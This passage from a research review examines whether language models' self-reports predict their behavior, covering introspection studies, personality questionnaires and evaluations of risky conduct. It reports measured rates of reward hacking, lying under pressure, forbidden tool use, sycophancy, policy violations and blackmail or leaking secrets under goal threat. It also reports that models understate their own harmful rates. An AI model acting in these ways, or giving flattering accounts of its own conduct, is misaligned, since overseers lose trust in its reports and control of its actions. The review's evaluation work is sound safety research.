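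$$S=\frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_1(a\mid g)\,P_2(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_1(a\mid g)^2\;\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_2(a\mid g)^2}}$$

where $P_1(a\mid g)$ is the share of model 1's continuations of $g$ that are $a$. Two models with identical shares have a similarity of 1, and two that never give the same continuation have a similarity of 0. The distance between them is $-\log S$, and a standard algorithm from genetics turns the distances into a tree. For five models descended from Mistral's, the tree had the same branching as the documented history. Each model needs only 4,096 short queries, and the researcher doesn't need access to its weights.

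No one appears to have applied these methods to self-reports yet, although a small or recent study could easily have gone unnoticed. The tools are available, but there are several obstacles to using them for this.

Statisticians use a number called lambda to measure how closely a trait follows a family tree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as closely as random wandering along the branches would predict). Macklin-Cordes and Round warn that lambda is somewhat unreliable with fewer than 20 cases, and many pools of models in this field are smaller than that.

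Another obstacle is that a tree gives each model a single line of descent, whereas a language model can take its weights from one ancestor and much of its training text from others. Linguists have a similar problem with words and features borrowed from neighboring languages, and Jäger says methods that combine descent with contact are still at an early stage. There is also some risk of circularity, because a tree built from answers resembling the behavior researchers want to predict would already contain part of what they hope to explain. Yax and colleagues avoided this by keeping the texts used to build the tree separate from the benchmarks they predicted.

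Even with a perfect family tree of models, phylogenetic methods would correct only for inherited similarities. If each new round of training changes both how a model acts and how it describes itself, the two will change together along every branch, and these methods will treat the resulting correlation as genuine.

### Comparing a model with its near-twins

A model can show a self-advantage without any special access to itself. It resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so a report that fits similar models well will fit that model best. To account for this, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, deliberately used near-identical models as the comparison, whereas Blandfort and Pawar left out entries with the same weights.

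They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families. The OLMo models were the most useful, because they included versions trained on the same data in a different order. The task was to choose between two pieces of text, and the researchers measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities that the model assigned to the two texts:

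$$D = \log P(\text{text}_1)-\log P(\text{text}_2)$$

To get the prompted measure, the researchers asked the model a question, such as which sentence is better English, and compared the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2". When a question showed both texts, they averaged the results over both orders.

The first experiment used 1,048 pairs of sentences that differ in grammaticality, like "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". For the main analysis, the researchers kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. The second experiment was about which of two words better continues a text, with 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. The nonsense and random items have no correct answer, so a match between the two measures on them can't come from both being right.

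The researchers correlated every model's prompted answers with every model's direct preferences, which gives the same kind of matrix as for self-advantage. Then they fitted a regression:

$$M_{a,b} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1\, s_{a,b} + \delta_{k(a,b)} + e_{a,b}$$

Here $M_{a,b}$ is the correlation between model $a$'s prompted answers and model $b$'s direct preferences, and $s_{a,b}$ is the correlation between the two models' direct preferences. The term $\delta_{k(a,b)}$ depends on how the models are related and is zero when $a$ and $b$ are the same model. If models have special access to themselves, the other values of $\delta$ should be negative, because a model's answers should match any other model's preferences less well than similarity alone predicts.

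| Items | Effect of similarity, $\gamma_1$ | Different training order | Base and assistant version | Same family | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | .10 | .00 | .02 | .05 | .05 |
| Wikipedia | .40 | .01 | .01 | .05 | .05 |
| News | .83 | .01 | .01 | .06 | .07 |
| Nonsense | .49 | .01 | .01 | .07 | .08 |
| Random words | .56 | .02 | .00 | .07 | .09 |

Similarity had a clear effect on every set of items. None of the coefficients for relatives is negative, and those for the two closest kinds were all near zero and not significant. The positive coefficients for more distant relatives were significant, and Song and colleagues read them as a sign that models match themselves less well than expected. They could also mean that the effect of similarity levels off among very similar models, which a straight line can't capture. The researchers again found no sign of special access when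 they looked only at models with at least 70 billion parameters. Among the OLMo models alone, being the same model changed the correlation by between −.01 and +.01.

On grammar, all the models chose the correct sentence more often than chance under both methods, so their failures weren't due to misunderstanding the questions. But the two measures agreed only weakly, and in the main grammar analysis no model's prompted answers correlated above .25 with its own direct preferences. Large models' answers on grammar fitted the probabilities of other large models especially well, as one would expect if greater capability makes models more alike.

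The result has some limits as evidence about self-knowledge, because only three of the eight grammar questions asked which sentence the model itself would produce, and the main analysis averaged over all eight. A model asked which sentence is better English should answer according to English, even if it assigns the other sentence a higher probability.

The more similar two models are, the more convincing an advantage of one over the other would be, but the harder it is to detect. On the Wikipedia items, the answers of OLMo models correlated at about .35 with the probabilities of other OLMo models. If two twins' probabilities correlate at .95 and each model's answers draw only on its own probabilities, a model's advantage over its twin would be only about .02. The regression also treats the 441 cells of the matrix as independent, so it probably overstates the precision of the estimated differences.

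Lindsey considers this result alongside earlier experiments in which models predicted their own behavior. In one, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions, and these models did better than other models trained to predict the same answers. Lindsey concludes that models can predict themselves better than they predict others because each has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, and that this doesn't require explicit awareness of their own processing. Lindsey would call this ability self-modeling and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

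Song and colleagues agree with the last conclusion but apply a stricter test for privileged access. If a near-twin's probabilities fit a model's answers as well as the model's own probabilities do, they see no sign that the model has access to anything specific to itself. The two readings are compatible if near-twins share the relevant abstractions. Self-reports would then describe what a model has in common with its closest relatives, and a developer would still have to test a new version to learn how it differs from the previous one.

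## Results for personality traits and values

Most studies of personality traits and values have found that self-reports predict language models' behavior poorly. Not all of these studies compared models with one another. The evidence that self-reports do predict behavior comes mainly from studies that varied the prompt or looked within single models.

### Standard questionnaires and repeated runs

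Han and colleagues tested 18 models: six raw models, their assistant versions, and six larger assistants such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals.

Assistant training made the models' answers more stable across repeated runs, with about 40% less variation for the Big Five and 45% less for self-regulation. The traits also correlated with each other more as they do in people. Higher self-regulation scores went with lower neuroticism in the assistants, but there was no reliable relation in the raw models.

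To test whether the scores predicted behavior, Han and colleagues gave the 12 assistants tasks on risk-taking, stereotyping, sycophancy and honesty, similar to those Kocielnik and colleagues later used. The honesty task measured both overconfidence and whether a model gave the same confidence when asked again, which made five measures of behavior in total. Each model completed the questionnaires and tasks 27 times, three times under each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. Han and colleagues then estimated, separately for each model, how its trait scores related to each behavior.

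About 24% of these links were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that psychologists have found in people, such as more risk-taking with higher extraversion, compared with 50% for guessing. The published percentages imply that about 84 of the 350 links were significant, with 44 in the expected direction.

These relationships are across runs of the same model, so they can't show whether models with higher self-reported agreeableness are more sycophantic than others. Han and colleagues plot each model's average trait score against its average behavior but report no correlation across the 12 averages. Their pooled regressions combine runs from several models, so they may mix relationships within models with relationships between them. In those regressions, higher self-reported agreeableness was associated with significantly less sycophancy among the six small assistants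 and significantly more among the six large ones. The regression on all 12 found no clear relationship.

The design made links hard to find even within models. Han and colleagues chose assistants for the behavioral tests because their answers are stable, but stable answers leave little variation to correlate with anything. A questionnaire run and a task run also have little in common besides the system prompt and the temperature, and the regression already allows for both. So it is surprising that 24% of the links were significant, when chance alone should produce about 5%. Perhaps the settings change self-reports and behavior together, but differently in each model. The regressions may also have underestimated the uncertainty, since each had only 27 related runs.

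Checking whether models show the same direction as people is also different from testing self-knowledge. If models that call themselves agreeable were reliably less sycophantic, their reports would be useful even though people show the opposite pattern. But the direction varied among the 12 assistants, so no single rule of this kind would work for all of them. Only Alibaba's Qwen3 235B matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, at 82%. With 12 models, the chance that at least one would do so by luck is roughly one in four.

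### A questionnaire written for language models

A Big Five questionnaire asks whether someone is talkative or worries a lot. If such scores don't predict a model's behavior, that may be because these traits don't describe how models differ. Contreras tested this explanation by writing his 300 items about things language models visibly do. He started from 12 tendencies that AI researchers had already documented, including sycophancy, over-refusal and unrequested detail. A typical item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

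He found the traits using factor analysis, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together. The five traits use 100 of the 240 agree-or-disagree items. He separately analyzed another 60 items, which were short scenarios.

For the behavioral criterion, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each trait, and collected five responses to each from every model, for 2,500 in total. The 151 human raters produced 906 ratings of 300 of these responses. They rated the responses on statements such as "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked", which measures guardedness. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also rated all the responses on the same statements, except that none rated responses from its own developer's models.

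The table gives the between-model correlations. The second column of figures corrects the first for noise in both measures.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings (95% interval) | Corrected for noise | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 (−.21 to .46) | .26 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 (−.54 to .23) | −.18 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 (−.49 to .16) | −.18 | −.11 | .63 |
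| Boldness | .10 (−.33 to .47) | .14 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 (−.18 to .70) | .71 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 (−.07 to .18) | | .13 | .51 |

Ratings by humans and AI judges had an average correlation of .51, which shows that the models differ in ways observers can detect. The models' self-reports mostly don't track those differences. Guardedness provides the strongest evidence, because raters measured it most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself two standard deviations below average, while raters placed it slightly above.

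The intervals for single traits are wide, so each trait could still have a moderate correlation. Contreras also calculated the correlations using only the four requests written for each trait. The correlation was .35 for guardedness and −.42 for responsiveness, and the average across traits was .01. He treats these results as ideas for later studies because each model had only six to nine ratings per trait. The reliability of the responsiveness ratings was about zero, so the −.42 can't be evidence of a real relationship.

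### Verbosity, the partial exception

Only verbosity had a sizable correlation with human ratings. Correcting for noise raises the correlation from .40 to .71, but the interval then runs from about −.3 to beyond 1. This result is encouraging but not firm, and the other evidence on verbosity is mixed.

Counting features of the text avoids the noise of human ratings. Self-reported verbosity correlated at .12 with the number of words a model wrote and .26 with its number of disclaimers, and both intervals included zero. The correlation with offers of further help was .35, with an interval from .01 to .64. However, people's ratings of a model's verbosity correlated at only .18 with offers, compared with .44 with word count and .41 with disclaimers. Contreras concludes that the self-reports reflect how much unrequested material people perceive rather than length. With 25 models, the difference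 between .40 and .12 could also be due to chance.

Responsiveness was the other trait with usable text measures. Models that described themselves as more responsive did not use more headings and lists (.09), and they may have used fewer exclamation marks (−.41, though the interval just included zero).

Contreras also repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. The correlation for verbosity stayed positive but ranged from .20 to .47, so a good part of it depends on one developer's models. When he left out OpenAI's four models, the factor analysis no longer recovered verbosity well, although it still recovered most of the other traits. No correlation of .20 or more changed sign, so a single developer's models probably didn't mask a strong relationship for another trait.

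### Scales that reward agreeing or disagreeing

Contreras argues that borrowed human vocabulary can't explain his result, because his items describe model behavior. But his published scoring key, which reverse-scores all 29 responsiveness items, gives a reason for caution. A model gets a high score by disagreeing with every item, including both "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification" and "I follow a user's instructions exactly as stated". It is hard to see how both statements could be false of the same model.

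The same problem affects other traits. All 26 deference items are also reverse-scored, so agreeing with them lowers the deference score. Many describe good conduct, such as matching the length of a response to the complexity of the question. The finding that every model "rejects a deferential description of itself" therefore mostly reflects models agreeing that they do such things. None of the guardedness or boldness items are reverse-scored, so agreeing with them always raises the score.

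Acquiescence is psychologists' term for a habit of agreeing with statements regardless of what they mean. They usually guard against it by including opposite statements in a scale, so that agreeing with everything gives a middling score. Contreras reversed the wording of about half his items for this reason, but the factor analysis grouped items by how models answered them, and opposite statements counted in the same direction.

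Some of his other results fit this interpretation. Responsiveness, where disagreement raises the score, correlated at −.63 with boldness, where agreement raises it. Deference and guardedness correlated at −.64. Not every such pair of traits was strongly related, so acquiescence can't be the only explanation. Contreras acknowledges that acquiescence may inflate the scales' consistency, but he reports average gaps of at most .22 points between forward and reversed items. Some models could still agree more readily than others even if the average gap is small, and correlations between models depend on those differences.

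On the Big Five questionnaire in the same study, models again agreed with statements that they are extraverted and, to a lesser degree, with statements that they are not. The full extraversion scale had an internal consistency of only .17, so Contreras used just the items worded in the extraverted direction.

His study therefore shows that these questionnaire scores predict behavior poorly, but it is weaker evidence about whether models know their own tendencies. For instance, a model may know how closely it follows instructions even if its responsiveness score mostly reflects how often it disagrees. Verbosity has the most uniform items of the five traits, many of them about adding things nobody asked for, which may be why its scores came closest to matching behavior.

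### When AI judges agree with self-reports

For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at .53 with the AI judges' ratings but only .18 with human ratings, although humans and judges agreed with each other at .59. A researcher who had only the judges' ratings would have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well.

Part of the gap may come from noise, because the judges rated all 2,500 responses and people rated only 300. But correcting for noise raises the figure from human ratings only to .26. A direct test of the difference gave p = .04, which would not be significant after correcting for the five traits tested.

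Contreras also checked whether one shared quality could explain all three measures. If it did, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two:

$$r_{\text{self,human}} \ge r_{\text{self,judge}} \times r_{\text{human,judge}} = .53 \times .59 \approx .32$$

The observed .18 is .14 below the limit, which suggests that self-reports and judges share something that human raters don't. But the interval for this shortfall, −.07 to .36, includes zero, so sampling error could account for it.

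When Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation with the judges rose from .53 to .67, so longer or more heavily formatted responses do not explain the agreement. He suggests that training has given models and judges a common standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like. Capability, which he did not control for, could also explain the agreement. More capable models might both reject contradictory statements more often, which raises their responsiveness score, and write responses that the judges find more specific.

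Researchers can't validate self-reports with AI judges alone, and adding more judges won't help if they all share the same bias. To detect a shared bias, researchers need human ratings of at least some responses. The risk is smaller for simple tasks, such as deciding which of two actions a response recommends, than for rating an abstract quality.

### Advice in situations where people disagree

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, used a judge for that simpler job. They also matched self-reports to behavior more closely than the other trait studies did. They turned statements from human questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into statements about giving advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that upset people do so.

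A language model then wrote 16 scenarios for each of 155 statements. In each scenario, a user describes a choice between an action that follows the statement and one that goes against it. In one, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Three people had to agree that a scenario tested its statement, which left 2,262 scenarios. To test this check, Taubenfeld and colleagues paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, and reviewers rejected 87% of them, compared with 8% normally.

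Ten other people chose the better action in each scenario. The researchers sampled 20 responses from each of 25 models, and a judge model identified which action each response recommended. The judge's decisions matched the researchers' in all 100 examples they reviewed. For the self-reports, models rated their agreement with the advice statements on a seven-point scale.

Taubenfeld and colleagues limited their main comparison to scenarios where less than 70% of people agreed on an action. A model that generally recommends considering the other person's view could reasonably make an exception when that view is harmful, and the exception would not make its self-report wrong. They argue that the model's own tendency should have more influence when people disagree.

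All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Taubenfeld and colleagues also report that self-reports often failed to rank the models correctly within each trait. They show this only in a scatter plot, with no correlation or confidence interval. They describe the relationship in another plot, which covers all scenarios, as even weaker. Without the coefficients, readers can't tell a correlation near zero from one of .3, which would usually not be significant with 25 models.

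The mismatch in impulsiveness is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks. A midpoint rating need not mean recommending an action half the time, and the percentage depends on how tempting the writer made each action. A model can also endorse "think before acting" as general advice and still tell someone to act quickly in a dilemma where people are split. The models' ranking is a better test because they all faced the same scenarios.

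But the models may not have differed enough for a strong correlation. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one response from each of ten large models from different series and measured the share that recommended whichever action was more popular among the ten. This share averaged at least 83%, even in scenarios where people were evenly split. If the models had chosen at random, it would have averaged about 62%. The large models therefore mostly gave the same advice, which leaves fewer differences for accurate self-reports to predict. The smaller models followed human consensus much less reliably, so they may have added some variation to the full set of 25.

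The instructions required models to answer in at most two sentences and recommend exactly one action, because most models otherwise said that both actions were possible. The scores therefore describe what a model recommends when a user insists on a choice. A model's ratings of its general advice may describe its unrestricted responses better than these forced choices.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also compared statements within each model, testing whether a model more often followed the statements it agreed with more strongly. The results were inconsistent, and for several traits the trend was negative. A model could do well on this test just by knowing how models typically behave, so the results suggest that the ratings don't even reliably reflect which kinds of advice are common.

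### Evidence from persona prompts and stated preferences

The best-known evidence for trait scores comes from *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2025). According to Contreras, it covers 18 models and more than half a million questionnaire answers. For the largest assistant models, it reports correlations of about .80 to .90 between different measures of the same trait, as evidence of convergent validity. Prompts that gave a model a personality also changed the text it wrote in the expected direction.

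The second finding connects trait scores to models' behavior, but the variation came from the prompts. A model told that it is extremely outgoing will describe itself as outgoing and write outgoing text because it is following the same instruction in both cases. This shows that the model understands trait words and can act on them consistently, but not that it could report how outgoing it is without such a prompt.

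Removing the average profile would also be a useful test. If different models respond similarly to a persona, one model's questionnaire answers will predict another model's writing about as well as they predict its own. The self-advantage would then be close to zero despite a high correlation across personas. High convergent validity can't establish self-knowledge either, since two questionnaires can produce the same self-description even when it doesn't match the model's behavior.

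Persona prompts that change a model's self-reports don't always change its behavior. Han and colleagues gave models an agreeable persona in three ways. Each time, self-reported agreeableness differed clearly from ordinary runs, but sycophancy differed only weakly and inconsistently. A self-regulated persona raised self-reported self-regulation without reliably changing risk-taking. According to Taubenfeld and colleagues, Zou and colleagues (2024) similarly found, in *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, only a weak correlation between the self-reports of chatbots with prompted personas and the personalities people perceived in them.

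The difference probably depends on how directly the persona applies to the task. An instruction to be outgoing has obvious consequences for writing a social media post, but it is much less obvious how many cards an agreeable player should turn over, or whether an agreeable adviser should change its mind about a moral dilemma.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that preferences predicted some behavior in models that had not been told to adopt a persona. They measured which entities five models preferred, then examined how the models behaved when those entities came up in ordinary requests. All five gave donation advice that favored the entities they preferred. Effects on task performance were mixed.

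This variation is natural in that no prompt assigned the preferences. But the study compares entities within each model, so a ranking that most models share would be enough to produce the result. If nearly all models prefer the same charities, each model's stated preferences will also predict the other models' advice. The result shows that stated preferences can predict advice. Comparing each model's advice with other models' preferences would show how much of this is specific to the model.

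Stating a preference for a charity is also very similar to recommending it to a donor. Taubenfeld and colleagues matched statements closely to advice too, but their statements were general principles, which leave room for exceptions, unlike a preference between two named charities. This may explain why the preferences predicted advice and the principles did not.

### Why trait self-reports fail

The results may be poor partly because the tests borrow human concepts, especially in the study by Han and colleagues, which used standard human questionnaires. Contreras's items did no better on average, which suggests that new vocabulary isn't enough. But because of the scoring problem, his study doesn't rule out borrowed concepts as a cause as firmly as he claims.

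The survey format is a better-supported explanation. The models' rankings on Contreras's scenario questions were unrelated to their rankings on his agree-or-disagree statements, so at least one of the two formats must be a poor guide to what models do. He compared only the agree-or-disagree scores with human ratings, so the scenario answers might have predicted behavior better. Questions about what a model would do in a specific case are closer to the behavior than general statements are.

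Rewording alone seems to disrupt self-reports less. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, gave 41 models three versions of a questionnaire with no shared sentences. Scores on the same trait correlated at .84 on average between versions. When the researchers repeated the original version eight months after the first data collection, the new scores correlated at .93 with the earlier ones. Models can thus describe themselves consistently across different wordings, as long as the task remains rating statements.

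In their theory, that self-description comes from training. They derived two traits from models' answers rather than from human psychology. One covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning, as in "even little things can make me happy". The other covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and ambitions such as gaining power. According to the theory, developers train models to claim the first kind of inner life and avoid claiming the second.

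Plisiecki and colleagues tested this on 67 pairs of open models, each measured before and after assistant training. The warmth score rose in 62 pairs, by an average of .20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose on average for the models from all 11 organizations. This is good evidence that training produces the warm self-description, because each pair compares two versions of the same model.

The evidence on distress is less uniform. The average score hardly changed (+.04), but changes in individual pairs ranged from −.39 to +.41. Size was unrelated to the score in raw models (.11), while larger trained models scored lower (−.42). The researchers found this pattern by exploring the data, so it needs confirmation. It also complicates Han and colleagues' finding that neuroticism fell with training in their six pairs. Training may often lower self-reported distress in some model families but not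 in general.

Of the 41 models, the quarter with the lowest distress scores endorsed distress items at .19 when answering as themselves and at .47 when simulating a person. The highest-scoring quarter barely changed, from .54 to .58. The low scores therefore reflect how these models answer about themselves rather than an inability to endorse the items.

If developers differ in which claims they encourage models to make, the models will differ on questionnaires in ways that need not match their behavior. For instance, the items on a neuroticism scale are largely about worry and distress. A model trained to say it has no feelings will get a low score, but that score need not predict how many cards it turns over in a risk-taking task. The self-reports would be stable and would separate models reliably, but their correlation with risk-taking would be near zero.

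In Contreras's data, self-reported guardedness ranged from 2.77 to 4.67 on a five-point scale, and Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than most models did. This variation doesn't quite fit his similar explanation for guardedness, that models call themselves careful however they act. Developers may instead have trained their models on different messages about caution, with some emphasizing safety and others a willingness to help. But the self-descriptions don't simply differ by developer, since GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5, from three different developers, had nearly identical profiles (correlations of .87 to .93).

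Trained self-presentation and an unsuitable survey format could both affect models' self-reports. A model may be especially likely to repeat the self-description it learned in training when asked to rate general statements about itself. That description is less useful for answering a question about a specific request. The strongest evidence so far for the training explanation concerns feelings and experiences, which are hard to check against behavior. To test this explanation for observable traits, such as caution, researchers would need to measure both self-reports and behavior before and after the same training run.

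## Results for rates of risky and undesirable behavior

On trait questionnaires, models report how strongly they agree with general statements, and people can dispute which behavior would match an answer. A predicted rate is easier to check. If a model predicts that it would abandon a correct answer in 10 out of 100 cases, a tester can count the cases. Blandfort and Pawar collected such predictions for nine evaluations, most of them about harmful behavior, and compared them with predictions that require no self-knowledge.

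### The nine evaluations

In the pushback test, each school subject is a condition. A subject's rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons, measured on 20 questions. Blandfort and Pawar used 34 subjects to choose the best version of each method and kept the other 23 for a single final test.

Llama-3.3-70B forecast a rate of 0% for every subject, so its self-report could not rank the subjects. When Llama saw the exact exam questions and made a forecast for each, its forecasts correlated at .20 with its measured rates. The other models' average rates, which can be calculated without querying Llama, correlated at .37 with Llama's measured rates.

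The other evaluations follow the same pattern, with different conditions:

| Evaluation | What the researchers counted | One condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pushback | Correct answers abandoned after the user disagrees | A school subject |
| Reward hacking | Exam answers the model believes are wrong but picks because they earn the most points | A school subject |
| Discrimination | Gap in favorable decisions, such as loans or parole, compared with a 40-year-old white man | A type of decision and a demographic group |
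| Forbidden tools | Use of a forbidden tool under growing pressure, instead of a safe one | A task scenario |
| Lying under pressure | Claims that contradict what the model says when asked neutrally | A topic and a style of prompt |
| Airline policy | Forbidden changes to a reservation at a customer's insistence | A customer's request |
| Airline transfers | Conversations handed to a human, in the same episodes | A customer's request |
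| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting a person die when the model's goal is under threat | A combination of goal and threat |

The ninth evaluation measures accuracy on exams, and the overall averages below include it.

The twelve entries cover nine base models from six labs. The smaller models are Llama-3.3-70B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3.7-Plus. The larger ones, which the paper calls frontier models, are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only the frontier models appear twice, once with reasoning off and once with it on.

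### Asking about the model itself doesn't help

The next table shows average correlations between predicted and measured rates. Each correlation is calculated across conditions for one model on one evaluation. Most averages cover 93 usable combinations of model and evaluation, but those for the choice between two situations and the two predictions from measured rates cover only 85 or 86. A prediction that is the same for every condition counts as a correlation of zero.

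| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| **From a description of the situation** | |
| Model's estimate of its own rate | .04 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | .16 |
| Model's choice of the situation where it would do it more | .22 |
| **From the model's measured rates in other conditions** | |
| Model's own prediction | .19 |
| Another model's prediction | .28 |
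| **From the exact test items** | |
| Model's prediction about itself | .24 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | .28 |
| Average of the other models' predictions about themselves | .35 |
| **From the other models' behavior** | |
| Average of their measured rates | .53 |

Models' answers predicted their behavior better when the questions gave more information, but asking about the model itself did not help. When models saw the exact test items, asking about a generic subject worked as well as asking about "you". The average of other models' self-predictions predicted a model's behavior better than its own self-prediction did, partly because averaging cancels out individual errors.

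The original question about AI in general had a preamble that the question about the model itself lacked, and both described the situation to the model as "you". Blandfort and Pawar therefore wrote versions that describe an unnamed assistant in the third person and differ only in whom the final question is about. On the development data, these versions gave nearly the same results for the model itself and for AI in general, both with a description alone (.07 and .06) and with the test items (.37 and .38). The generic question's advantage in the first group of the table is therefore fragile, since it disappeared when the description no longer addressed the model as "you".

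Each model's item-informed predictions correlated almost as well with other models' behavior (.25) as with its own (.27). The .27 is slightly higher than the .24 in the table because this comparison leaves out constant predictions. Self-reports based on a description alone were also generic. In the discrimination test, the smaller models' self-reports correlated at .74 with one another but only .35 with the models' own behavior.

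Models that were shown records of past behavior predicted themselves no better than they predicted each other. Six models each read the measured rates of all six, labeled by name, and predicted the missing rates. They scored .24 when predicting themselves and .25 when predicting the others. So when a model uses its history to describe itself, the useful information is in the history, and another model can use it equally well.

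This argument has a partial gap for the question that asked models to choose between two situations. It had the highest correlation (.22) of the ways of asking from a description, but the results include no version of it about AI agents in general. Self-knowledge is still an unlikely explanation, because the models' choices fit other models' behavior about as well as their own.

### Where there was something to know

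The next table shows the results alongside the knowable self-specific share, which is the part of the reliable variation that the other models' average behavior doesn't explain. All figures except the share and the number of conditions are average correlations.

| Evaluation | Knowable share | Conditions | Self-report | Items, about itself | Items, about AI in general | Other models' behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
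| Airline policy | .97 | 7 | .01 | .11 | −.09 | −.09 |
| Discrimination | .76 | 33 | −.11 | .26 | .26 | .31 |
| Airline transfers | .69 | 7 | .08 | .22 | .02 | .38 |
| Forbidden tools | .62 | 10 | .00 | .06 | .43 | .46 |
| Pushback | Intermediate | 23 | .03 | .37 | .43 | .67 |
| Lying under pressure | Intermediate | 9 | .08 | .20 | .37 | .73 |
| Reward hacking | .10 | 23 | .02 | .29 | .38 | .89 |
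| Agentic misalignment | Not given | 24 | .19 | .18 | .27 | .30 |

Reward hacking is almost useless for testing self-knowledge, because the models hardly differ in which subjects they do it on. The airline tests had much more model-specific behavior to predict. They are also the only tests here where asking about the model itself predicted behavior better than asking about AI in general, by .20 for both policy violations and transfers.

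But each airline correlation is based on only seven customer requests. Even if the true correlations were zero, an average over 11 independent entries would usually fall between about −.24 and .24, and the range is wider here because the entries aren't fully independent. The two tests also use the same conversations, so they don't confirm each other. It's therefore unclear whether the leads reflect a little self-knowledge or chance. Some of the variation that counts as model-specific is probably noise too, since the researchers measured each request only eight times.

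The models also had less information to predict from in the four agentic evaluations (the two airline tests, forbidden tools and agentic misalignment). They saw how a conversation or task began but not how it would develop. A model might be able to predict its own habits but not how a stubborn customer will argue over forty steps. Some of the evaluations with the most model-specific behavior were therefore also among the hardest for self-prediction.

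The discrimination test provides the best evidence against self-knowledge. It has 33 conditions and a high knowable share, and its questions include all the relevant information. Yet models' predictions about themselves and about AI in general were equally accurate, at .26. The test's weakness is its small number of models, since noisy measurements left only seven of the twelve entries usable.

### The small signal that remained

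Blandfort and Pawar also calculated the partial correlation between self-predictions and behavior, controlling for the other models' average behavior. It was .04 (interval −.06 to .14) for self-reports from a description and .12 (interval .05 to .20) for item-informed predictions. For item-informed predictions, it was positive in 52 of 87 combinations.

Most of this remaining signal came from pushback (.21) and discrimination (.15). The researchers had predicted the discrimination result before the final test, but not the pushback result. Neither is strong evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can get a positive partial correlation by reading the test items well. The raw correlations favor this explanation. If models were using self-knowledge in these two evaluations, answers to the question about "you" should have correlated more strongly with behavior than answers to the generic question,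 but the correlations were tied for discrimination and the generic question's was higher for pushback.

Some models' answers about pushback were informative but reversed, since they rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they gave in most. When the researchers used each model's behavior to decide whether to flip its answers, the correlation for item-informed choices between two situations rose from .23 to .35 on the development data. However, an evaluator would have to measure the model's behavior before using this procedure, and it slightly lowered the average for most methods.

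### A flattering shift in level

The wording of the question did affect how high models' predictions were overall, which correlations across conditions don't measure. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, models' estimates for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general (interval 11 to 19). The difference was 9 points when models were shown the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models rated themselves higher than AI in general.

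The table gives the average error of the estimates from a description, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the model predicted a lower rate of harmful behavior than the test measured.

| Evaluation | Asked about itself | Asked about AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| Pushback | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| Airline policy | −12 | −5 |
| Forbidden tools | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
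| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 |

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the generic question gives the same information with less bias. Its average error over all nine evaluations is closer to zero (−7 points, against −19 for the question about the model itself), but partly because some errors cancel, such as the overestimate of reward hacking and the underestimate of forbidden tool use. Regardless of direction, the typical error was 27 points for the generic question and 25 for the other. The generic question is still the better choice for an evaluator who wants to avoid false reassurance, but it won't give more accurate rates.

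"Flattering" describes the direction of the shift, not a motive. Models tend to state a policy when asked about themselves but estimate a frequency when asked about AI in general. On the test items, models answered 0% about themselves and something higher about AI in general in 27% of pairs, while the reverse occurred in 3%. The researchers added this analysis of the shift after seeing the final results, though they had predicted in advance that self-reports would understate the measured rates.

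### Attempts to get past the denial

If models have accurate self-knowledge of their harmful tendencies but don't report it, a less incriminating question should help. Blandfort and Pawar tried a method from survey research called a list experiment, in which the model is given a list of behaviors and reports only how many it would engage in. Comparing the answers with and without the sensitive behavior on the list gives an estimate for that behavior without the model reporting it directly. Across four evaluations and six models, the correlation between these estimates and behavior was .00 (interval −.09 to .10).

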